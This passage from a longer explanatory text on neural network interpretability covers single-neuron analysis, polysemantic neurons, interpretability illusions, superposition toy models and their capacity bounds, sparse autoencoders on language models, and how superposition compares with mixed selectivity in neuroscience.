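Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted a score that did not depend on someone's impression of a few pictures. They assembled images in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit in an image network, they marked the areas where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, and compared these with the areas labelled as, for example, lamps:

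score = area in both / area in either

A unit counted as a detector if its score passed 0.04, and it kept only its highest-scoring label. This threshold was fairly low. If the unit's areas and the lamps each covered 1,000 of 200,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels would be enough, although chance would produce only about five. Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, people had been able to interpret 194 of the 256 units. For these units, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by other people.

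*Curve Detectors* (2020), by Nick Cammarata and his colleagues, is the most thorough study of individual artificial neurons. It examined ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Cammarata sorted by hand more than 800 images from across the whole range of one neuron's activations, without seeing how strongly each image activated it. Nearly all the images with the strongest activations contained curves at the neuron's preferred angle. The team also drew artificial curves, some of which raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. When they rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew, much as the responses of V1 cells with different preferred angles would.

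*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) added evidence from the weights leading into these neurons. Those weights implement an understandable method for detecting curves. When the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow that method, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

Even these neurons were not perfect curve detectors. The one that Cammarata studied was active in 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and most of the weak cases were not clear curves. When the team weighted each case by the size of the activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. They attributed the rest to subtle curves that Cammarata had missed and to noisy images. The ten neurons also did not cover every angle, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later reported feature directions that respond to curves at the missing angles.

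### Random directions

The first serious challenge to reading single neurons came before any of these results. Researchers can rank images by their position along any direction in activation space, not just along a single neuron's axis. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images furthest along randomly chosen directions with the images that most excited single neurons.

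Images that strongly activated a single unit looked no more coherent as a set than images that strongly activated a random direction, meaning a random combination of units. In a network that read handwritten digits, one random direction responded most to digits with a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom, and one unit responded most to digits with a round stroke at the top or a straight one at the bottom. Photographs gave similar results in AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

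But they judged the pictures by eye and gave no counts. Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with their score. They randomly rotated the activation space of the 256 units in one AlexNet layer, so that each new axis mixed all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, yet the new axes matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original units had. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

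The two results are compatible because the tests differ. A direction that favours a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom passes a test of whether the images that score highest along it have something in common. It would probably fail a test of whether it picks out one concept from a fixed list.

But the second test could not show that a unit had only one meaning, since it kept only one label for each unit. Bau and colleagues' examples included a unit active for horses and dogs, and another for white ellipsoids and jets. They described these as generalisations, which is plausible for the animals but less so for the jets. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already reported units in the later layers of an image network that responded to very different things. For one of them, activation maximisation kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

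### Removing selective units

If selective neurons are the important ones, a network should suffer most when it loses them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a measure adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation for the class of image that excites it most, and m₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6, and a unit active for only one class scores 1.

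Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In one that classified small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, removing selective units also did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or finding the input that most activates each one, might be misleading. They noted that their results fitted work by neuroscientists such as Rigotti, who had read task information from populations of neurons with little individual selectivity.

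They acknowledged, though, that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A perfect curve detector would have low class selectivity, because clocks, cups and wheels all have curves.

Removing units one at a time can also miss the importance of units that duplicate each other. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), another team confirmed the result for single units in 2018, but when the team removed many units together, it found signs that selectivity helped. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos avoided the problem by adding a term to the training objective that penalised selectivity or, with the opposite sign, rewarded it. They found that networks did not need class-selective units to perform well and that selectivity sometimes made them perform worse, as summarised in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). *On the special role of class-selective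 neurons in early training* (2023) also supports Morcos and colleagues, reporting that in a fully trained network, removing the most class-selective units in turn did less damage than removing units at random.

These experiments show that the neurons that are easiest to label are not necessarily the ones a network relies on most. Explaining a network by labelling its clearest neurons could therefore miss more important ones, though the experiments do not show that selective neurons are meaningless.

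### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, or 4e:55, came to represent the problem. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues used the term "polysemantic" for neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated inputs.

Activation maximisation on the neuron that responds to cats and cars produces eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with nothing obvious in common. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety, points out that if the neuron detected a shared property such as sleekness, the images that strongly excite it should also include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, but they don't.

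Polysemantic neurons make it especially hard to trace how a network computes something. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. A positive weight might exist because cat faces are evidence for cats, but it would also link car fronts to something unrelated.

After thousands of hours of studying neurons, Olah and colleagues still thought that most were understandable. But they defined a feature as a direction, which might or might not coincide with a neuron. They suggested that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that neurons can also become polysemantic for a simpler reason, when a network has few features but represents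 them along directions that don't line up with its neurons. Both explanations give researchers a reason to look for directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to neurons.

### Three meanings for one neuron

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar problem in BERT, a language model from Google. They ran sentences through the model and looked at those that most strongly activated individual neurons in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from questions on the website Quora were about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each collection alone would have suggested a different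 label for the neuron, and each label would have seemed clear and well supported.

To see how common this was, the researchers showed people sets of ten sentences from four collections and asked whether each set had a pattern, without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Sentences in the set | Sets in which both judges saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
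| Top ten for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Ten at random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

On average, each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The first two rows also give the count that was missing from the 2013 paper, in this case for a language model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explained the illusion partly by how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Different collections of sentences occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in one collection need not resemble those in another. People are also good at seeing patterns, and some of the judges found far more patterns than others.

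Some of the apparent meaning was real. For 1.9 per cent of the pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, and this held in all four collections. By chance, such a trend would appear in about one pairing in 60 in a single collection, and almost never in all four. But these trends span the whole range of activations and are seldom visible in the top ten sentences.

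### What the top examples leave out

The error that Bolukbasi and colleagues exposed also affects activation maximisation and the random-direction test of 2013. All of them judge a neuron by the inputs that excite it most. An invented neuron shows how this can hide a second meaning. Suppose that a researcher runs 10,000 passages of text through a model and records one neuron:

| Kind of passage | Passages | Activation for each | Total activation |
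|---|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Recipes | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Anything else | 9,450 | 0 | 0 |

The top 20 passages are all song lyrics, so the researcher labels the neuron a lyrics neuron. Activation maximisation would probably produce something like lyrics too, and even the top 0.5 per cent of activations, the cut-off in *Network Dissection*, contains only the 50 lyrics. But recipes make up 83 per cent of the neuron's total activation, and a later unit that responds whenever the neuron's activation exceeds 4 would respond to both recipes and lyrics. If the collection had contained no lyrics, the researcher would have labelled it a recipe neuron.

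A random sample of 20 passages from the 550 that activate the neuron would include about 18 recipes. This is roughly why Cammarata drew his images from the whole range of activations. But sampling does not help much with very rare meanings. If the neuron also responded to a subject that appears in one passage in ten million, the researcher would have to guess what to look for.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to the second word of "prime factors" and to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. The 20 examples that activated it most strongly showed almost none of this variety. In a larger collection of text, 16 of the top 20 came from German words that begin with "Schönhe".

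### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues chose a feature, such as whether a text is in French, and looked for the neurons that best predict it, rather than choosing a neuron and looking for what excites it. They used sparse probes, which predict a feature from a weighted sum of the activity of at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the best single neuron. If a feature needs a larger k, it may be spread over several neurons, or it may be a combination of simpler features that each have their own neuron. They probed for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training).

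In the early layers, researchers mostly found neurons that responded to a mixture of things. For example, three neurons in one layer responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many other things, some of them more strongly. No single neuron reliably identified the phrase, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested, because other phrases rarely activated all three.

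In the middle layers, some neurons did seem to have a single meaning. One kind was active throughout French text and almost nowhere else. Gurnee and colleagues set the output of one such neuron to zero and measured the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The loss on French text rose by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 44 times as many neurons. This suggests that other neurons in the larger model carried much of the same information, although two models are too few to establish a rule.

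Removing the neuron hardly affected text in other languages, and a removal test that averages over all inputs can hide such a narrow effect. If French made up 1 per cent of the test text, an 8 per cent rise in its loss would raise the overall loss by only roughly 0.08 per cent. A neuron that matters a great deal for one kind of input can therefore look unimportant in the test that Morcos and colleagues used.

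Gurnee and colleagues thought that the French neurons probably had one meaning, but stressed how hard this is to prove. One of them also responded to French names in English text, so its meaning was not exactly "French". Good overall scores can also mislead. Another neuron seemed an excellent detector of research paper titles, but these accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower its score.

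They also explained why some neurons are more likely than others to be meaningful. Inside most layers, each neuron's sum passes separately through a simple nonlinear function, which creates some tendency for features to line up with individual neurons. The running total that a language model passes from layer to layer has no such step, so there is no particular reason to expect its axes to be meaningful. The "neurons" that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied were axes of this running total. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence against trusting top examples, but weaker evidence against interpreting neurons in general.

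### Why the 2013 result did not settle the matter

Szegedy and colleagues published their result more than three years before the sentiment neuron was reported, and hybrid images such as the dog and bathtub appeared a year before it. Olah had also discussed neuron 4e:55 in 2017. Yet *Zoom In* described researchers as still divided in 2020. Some took meaningful neurons for granted, while others thought the reported cases were mistakes.

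One reason researchers kept reading single neurons is that the early evidence against doing so was weak. It consisted of rows of pictures in which random directions seemed as easy to interpret as neurons, but the test may have been too lenient. *Network Dissection* made the first systematic count, and its results favored neurons. The sentiment neuron and the curve detectors then passed much harder tests, which used whole datasets and direct intervention in the network.

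Researchers can also learn little about the typical neuron from a few successes. Radford and colleagues described one unit out of 4,096, and the curve detectors are ten neurons in a single layer. Researchers could correctly interpret clear neurons for years without learning what share of neurons are clear.

Perhaps most importantly, the 2013 result didn't give researchers an alternative to neurons. A layer has infinitely many directions, and random ones are no easier to interpret than neurons, so researchers needed a way to find better ones. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues showed that even a simple method could work. They grouped an image network's responses into clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. They mainly scored each direction by how similar its top five images were,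 which risks repeating the old error of judging by top images alone. But the new directions also did better than single neurons when the researchers tested them with images that excited them less strongly.

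## What is superposition, and how are feature directions found?

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, and it suggests looking instead for a large set of directions, only a few of which are in use for any one input. Researchers have produced superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data. Since 2023, they have also used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of candidate directions from language models. The evidence for superposition in large models is less direct, as is the evidence that the candidate directions are the features those models use.

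### More features than dimensions

The model starts with n features and a layer of m neurons. Each feature has a value f, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a direction w in activation space. The layer's activity, h, is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

or h = Wf for short, where W is a table with one column per direction.

If all the directions are at right angles, measuring h along one of them gives that feature's value, unaffected by the other features. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles. If n is larger than m, some directions must overlap, and measuring along one of these also picks up features along the others. Researchers call this interference.

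Shi and colleagues count overlapping features as superposed only if a single decoder, a rule that estimates feature values from h, can recover all of them to a stated accuracy. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with superposition as noisily simulating a larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

### Two features in one dimension

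In the smallest case, two features, f₁ and f₂, share a single neuron. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and they point in opposite directions, so the neuron's activation is h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero.

| Active features | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
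| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and it outputs zero for both. If each feature is active independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², or one input in 400 at p = 0.05. The average squared error, summed over the two features, is 2p², or 0.005. A neuron that perfectly represented only the first feature would have an error of p, or 0.05. Sharing the neuron gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

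The share of each feature's variance that the decoder explains is

1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

which is 95 per cent at p = 0.05 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01.

A linear decoder multiplies h by a number and adds a constant. Its best estimate of the first feature is p + h/2. At p = 0.05, it gives 0.55 when only the first feature is active, −0.45 when only the second is, and 0.05 otherwise. The two features contribute equally to the variance of h, so this decoder leaves half the variance of each unexplained, however rare they are. A researcher who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the neuron barely represents either feature. Adding a threshold makes the readout nonlinear, and a readout that fires when h exceeds 0.5 would detect the first feature as well as the ReLU does.

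### Five features in two dimensions

With two neurons, five features can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, the overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for non-neighbours. The table shows what a decoder measures along each direction before it applies a ReLU.

| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
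|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the first row, the squared interference adds up to 1.5, and over all five features to 7.5. Shi and colleagues give the minimum for n directions of length 1 in m dimensions as

n(n − m) / m

which is 5 × 3 / 2 = 7.5, so no other arrangement has less. Most of this interference is negative, and the ReLU removes it. A negative constant, or bias, can remove the two readings of 0.31 as well, but it also weakens the correct one. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained compensated with longer directions. If the directions are 1.2 times as long and the bias is −0.45, feature 1 reads 0.99 and the others read 0. The price is that a feature at half strength reads 0.27 instead of 0.5.

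When two neighbouring features are active together, their readings are also correct, though slightly too strong. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, the largest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. After the bias and the ReLU, only feature 2 remains, much like Földiák's "ghost" items in a dense code. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active together in only 2.3 per cent of inputs.

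Superposition can map different combinations of features to the same point, and no decoder can then tell them apart. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red (one third red, no green or blue) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue). Sparsity removes this ambiguity, because if at most two of red, green and blue can be present at once, every point has only one interpretation.

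### What the toy models learned

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. They generated lists of feature values, in which each value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A network compressed each list into fewer dimensions and tried to rebuild it:

h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here Wᵀh gives the dot product of h with each feature's direction, and b holds the biases. Training adjusted W and b to reduce the squared errors, each weighted by the importance assigned to its feature.

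In one experiment, the networks had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other 15. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them in overlapping directions, often starting by placing pairs of features in opposite directions. The most important features kept their own dimensions longest. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

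A smaller experiment with two features and one dimension separated the effects of sparsity and importance. The second feature was between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Depending on the settings, the network ignored it, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. The on/off example shows why. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a lower importance I, sharing costs p²(1 + I) and dropping the second costs pI, so sharing is better when

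p < I / (1 + I)

A second, equally important feature is worth storing if p is below one half. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, p must be below 9 per cent.

When all features were equally important, they fell into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension, which for directions of length 1 is

D = 1 / (1 + sum of squared overlaps with the other features)

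An opposite pair gives each feature a share of 1/2, and a pentagon gives each a share of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at these values and at those for triangles, tetrahedra and square antiprisms. Features that tended to occur together usually got directions at right angles, which prevented interference. Features that never occurred together often got opposite directions.

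These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that large models contain it, because the researchers chose the features, made them sparse and trained the network to preserve them. Nobody knows the full list of a language model's features or how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but thought the neat geometry might be partly specific to their model.

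Polysemantic neurons don't settle the question either. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which random starting weights left several features on one neuron, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each possible cause of polysemanticity contributes in a trained model. The three "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found fit superposition well, but they did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons.

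### How many features fit

The number of features a layer can hold depends mainly on k, the largest number active together, and on whether the decoder is linear.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that a layer's activity is a sum of feature directions. The second is that a weighted sum of the activity can recover each feature. The second claim is more demanding, as the widths show (constant factors left out):

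| Decoder | Width needed for n features, k active |
|---|---|
| One fixed weighted sum per feature | Between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |
| Sparse optimisation | k log(n/k) |

The k² comes from interference between active features. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so k active features can together cause interference of up to k/√m. Keeping this interference below an error ε requires m to exceed k²/ε². Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions and weights allows a much smaller m. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that stronger activity does not help, because it magnifies the signal and the interference equally.

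Sparse optimisation searches, separately for each input, for the feature values with the smallest total that would produce h. Ten times as many active features would need roughly ten times the width with this method, but roughly a hundred times with a linear decoder, whose required width grows with the square of the number of active features. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011) showed in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* that the width sparse optimisation needs is the best possible, up to a constant factor, for a standard form of the problem that tolerates small errors. With either decoder, the required width grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so each fixed addition to the width multiplies the number of features that fit.

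Guaranteeing recovery of every possible combination of k active features requires a number of neurons that grows with k². Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied on/off features with the same ReLU decoder as in the toy models. With m neurons, n features and well-spread directions, the decoder always identifies the active features if there are at most about √m of them. If the active features are random, it almost always succeeds with up to about m/log n. For 10,000 neurons and a million features, ignoring constant factors, the limits are 100 for guaranteed recovery and about 720 for random features. Real features are not random, so a trained network may do better or worse than 720.

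Garg and colleagues also show that features can be easy to recover even if their directions are far from perpendicular. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activity of two neurons and "happy" adds (1, 1). These directions are only 45 degrees apart, but subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's gives the value of "cat" exactly, and the second neuron's activity alone gives the value of "happy". The direction a feature adds to a layer's activity can therefore differ from the direction used to read it out, so "the direction of a feature" could mean either one.

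### Storing is easier than computing

Preserving features is easier for a layer than computing new ones. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that must output many "ands", each of which is on when two specific inputs are both on. For N outputs, the weights need about N log N bits to specify which "and" goes to which output. A layer with m inputs and m outputs has m² weights, so m must be at least about √(N log N). Leaving out constant factors, computing a million features requires a width of about 4,500, while storing a million requires only about 20 if few are active at once. This limit applies to a design that can handle any such assignment, and a network built for one task may need less.

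Elhage and colleagues found that training can produce some computation in superposition. Their network had to output the absolute value of each feature. This normally takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would handle 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network shared neurons between features and approximated the absolute values of more than 20. Many of these neurons had one large weight and several small ones, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from one feature and their weaker ones from several. Neurons in real networks look similar when the examples that activate them most strongly don't show their other meanings.

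Later experiments, also reviewed by Shi and colleagues, show that such a result can easily mislead. Braun and others (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the network did better than one that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and others (2026) traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of features in the task, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network without the mixing. When they used squared error, the network computed half the features and ignored the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over five to seven shared neurons. Whether a network learns to compute in superposition therefore depends on how its training penalises errors.

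### How a sparse autoencoder works

One response to superposition would be to train networks that don't have it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity*, their paper, explains why with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron makes better predictions even though there is no superposition.

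They therefore looked for the directions in a network that was already trained. The feature values and the directions are both unknown, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn both from a large collection of recorded activity. It has many more units than the layer has neurons. Its first part, the encoder, calculates a value for each unit:

cᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a list of weights, one per neuron, and bᵢ is a bias. The second part, the dictionary, holds a direction dᵢ for each unit and uses these to rebuild the activity:

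ĥ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

Most versions add a constant to this sum. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce

|h − ĥ|² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is a penalty on activity, and α sets its strength.

The penalty leads to directions that describe common patterns with a smaller total of values. Suppose two neurons often have the activity (3, 4). Two dictionary directions along the neurons' axes would need values of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7α. A single direction of length 1 that points at (3, 4) needs a value of 5, for a penalty of 5α. If the pattern is frequent enough, training will move a direction towards it. The directions must have a fixed length, or the SAE could reduce the penalty by making them longer and the values smaller.

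The penalty also makes the values too small. In this example, the best value is 5 − α/2 rather than 5. Later designs reduce this bias or avoid the penalty. One of them, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero.

Bricken and colleagues preferred this simple encoder to more powerful search methods partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network could not access. An SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary layer, so a later layer could plausibly extract the same features.

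### First results in language models

Researchers had looked for sparse directions in language data before anyone trained an SAE on a chatbot. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists work going back to 1989. In a study by Faruqui and others (2015), people were asked to pick out the word that did not belong with the others on a dimension. They were right 57 per cent of the time with ordinary word representations and 71 per cent with sparse ones.

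In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly studied two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They scored each direction by having a language model describe the text that activated it, then predict its activity on other text from the description alone. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. They compared 150 SAE units with equal numbers of the layer's own axes, random directions and directions from two older statistical methods.

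The SAE units scored much higher on average in the early layers. By layer 4 one of the older methods did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE had hardly any advantage. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five units in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. This main comparison used the running total that a model passes between layers. Nobody expects the axes of that total to be meaningful, so this was an easier test than a comparison with neurons.

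Cunningham and colleagues also tested how the units affected the model's output. One unit was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing its contribution mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". In another test, they changed which name a model used to complete a sentence, and they needed to alter fewer SAE units than directions from one of the older methods to get the same effect.

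Bricken and colleagues studied the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with between 512 and 131,072 units on 8 billion recorded activations, and studied one with 4,096 units in detail. They concluded that its typical unit was interpretable and that its units were less polysemantic than the neurons. However, they found no single satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working.

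In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the activity halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

| Units in the SAE | Share never active in a sample of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% |

On average, fewer than 300 units were active for each token, or piece of text. The rebuilt activity explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the original activity. The largest SAE had about 12 million working units, but this is not a count of the model's features, because several units may respond to nearly the same thing.

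One unit responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations for each of four units matched the units' proposed meanings. It rated the strong activations as highly consistent. But the researchers had picked these units because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings don't describe the typical unit.

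### What the new unit assumes

Replacing neurons with SAE units requires assumptions that recording one neuron did not. The first is that features are linear, meaning that each adds its own direction to the activity. Klindt and colleagues give an example from an image network, whose activity for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball together was close to the sum of its activities for pictures of each alone. The pattern held in ten examples, which is evidence that some features are linear, but not that all are. Klindt and colleagues also cite a theorem that certain networks learn linear representations, but Shi and colleagues note that the theorem requires as many dimensions as features, which rules out superposition.

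SAEs are also built on the assumption that each feature needs only one direction. Shi and colleagues describe language models that represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which take two dimensions. Changing activity within these two dimensions changed the models' answers to questions about dates. An SAE can only approximate such a circle, using several separate directions. Some researchers suspect that these circles are several related one-dimensional features squeezed together, so this example doesn't show how common multidimensional features are.

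Features are plausibly sparse in language, since most names and subjects come up rarely. Elhage and colleagues guess that people as little known as some of their own team appear in fewer than one token in a million. But the sparse activity of SAE units is only weak evidence that features are sparse, because SAE training penalises dense activity.

Finally, the features must be recoverable from the activity, and an SAE can rebuild the activity accurately without recovering them. For the two features that share one neuron, an SAE could have the directions 1 and −1, with the values ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). It would rebuild h perfectly for every input, even when both features are active and both values are zero. The mathematical guarantees mostly assume that the directions are known or well spread, but in a trained network researchers have to infer them. A feature may also develop across several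 layers, in which case an SAE trained on one layer would capture only part of it.

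## Are mixed selectivity and superposition the same thing?

The theories of mixed selectivity and superposition describe nearly opposite processes, although a neuron with mixed selectivity and a polysemantic neuron can look exactly alike because each responds to several things. In mixed selectivity, a population spreads a few task variables over more dimensions, which lets a simple readout classify their combinations. Superposition occurs when a layer packs many rare features into fewer dimensions than there are features, in such a way that a decoder can still recover each one. Some researchers argue that a single account covers brains and artificial networks. Their evidence suggests that single neurons are often a poor guide to what a population represents in either system, but it does not yet show that any brain area represents more features than it has neurons.

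### Expansion and compression

Shi and colleagues distinguish the two ideas in their survey of superposition. The table builds on their comparison and covers only nonlinear mixed selectivity, because linear mixing doesn't raise dimensionality.

| | Nonlinear mixed selectivity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | Task variables, such as a fruit and a smell | Features, such as French text or a famous bridge |
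| Number | Usually far fewer variables than neurons | More features than neurons |
| Presence | Every variable has a value on every trial | Only a few features are active for any input |
| Mixing | The effects interact | The feature directions add up |
| Reader | A linear readout | Usually a decoder with a nonlinear step |
| Gain | A readout can classify more combinations | A layer of the same width holds more features |

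Sharing a neuron between features lowers the error only if each feature is on less than half the time. The mouse in the earlier example always finds some fruit and has always smelled some breath. If strawberries and bananas are equally common, "strawberry" is on in half the trials, so sharing would not lower the error. Sharing helps with features like mentions of a particular bridge, which are absent from nearly all text.

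The mixing differs too. The nonlinear neuron in the mouse example fired 60 spikes a second for two strawberries, although the separate effects of fruit and smell add up to only 40. Superposition assumes that effects add up. We could restore the sum by counting "strawberry after a strawberry smell" as a third feature, worth 20 spikes a second. In the same way, we can rewrite any nonlinear code for on/off variables as a linear code for the variables and their combinations. But the number of features then grows quickly, from three for two variables to 1,023 for ten. Whether a population has more features than neurons may therefore depend on which combinations we count as features, and neither theory specifies which ones to count.

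The numbers in the best-known experiment also weigh against superposition. Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 prefrontal neurons in 24 conditions. Representing 24 conditions takes at most 23 axes, so there were about ten neurons for every axis. The same neurons may represent many things that the experiment did not vary, so superposition in the prefrontal cortex is still possible, but 24 conditions were far too few to detect it.

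### Mixed neurons without superposition

Suppose that two features each have their own neuron, so their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we rotate both directions anticlockwise by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the activities of the two neurons are

A = 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂

B = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂

| Active features | A and B before rotation | A and B after rotation |
|---|---|---|
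| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Second only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both neurons now depend on both features. An interpretability researcher might call them polysemantic, and a neuroscientist would say that they have linear mixed selectivity. (Firing rates can't be negative, but adding a constant to A would fix that.) Yet the directions are still perpendicular, because their dot product is

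0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0

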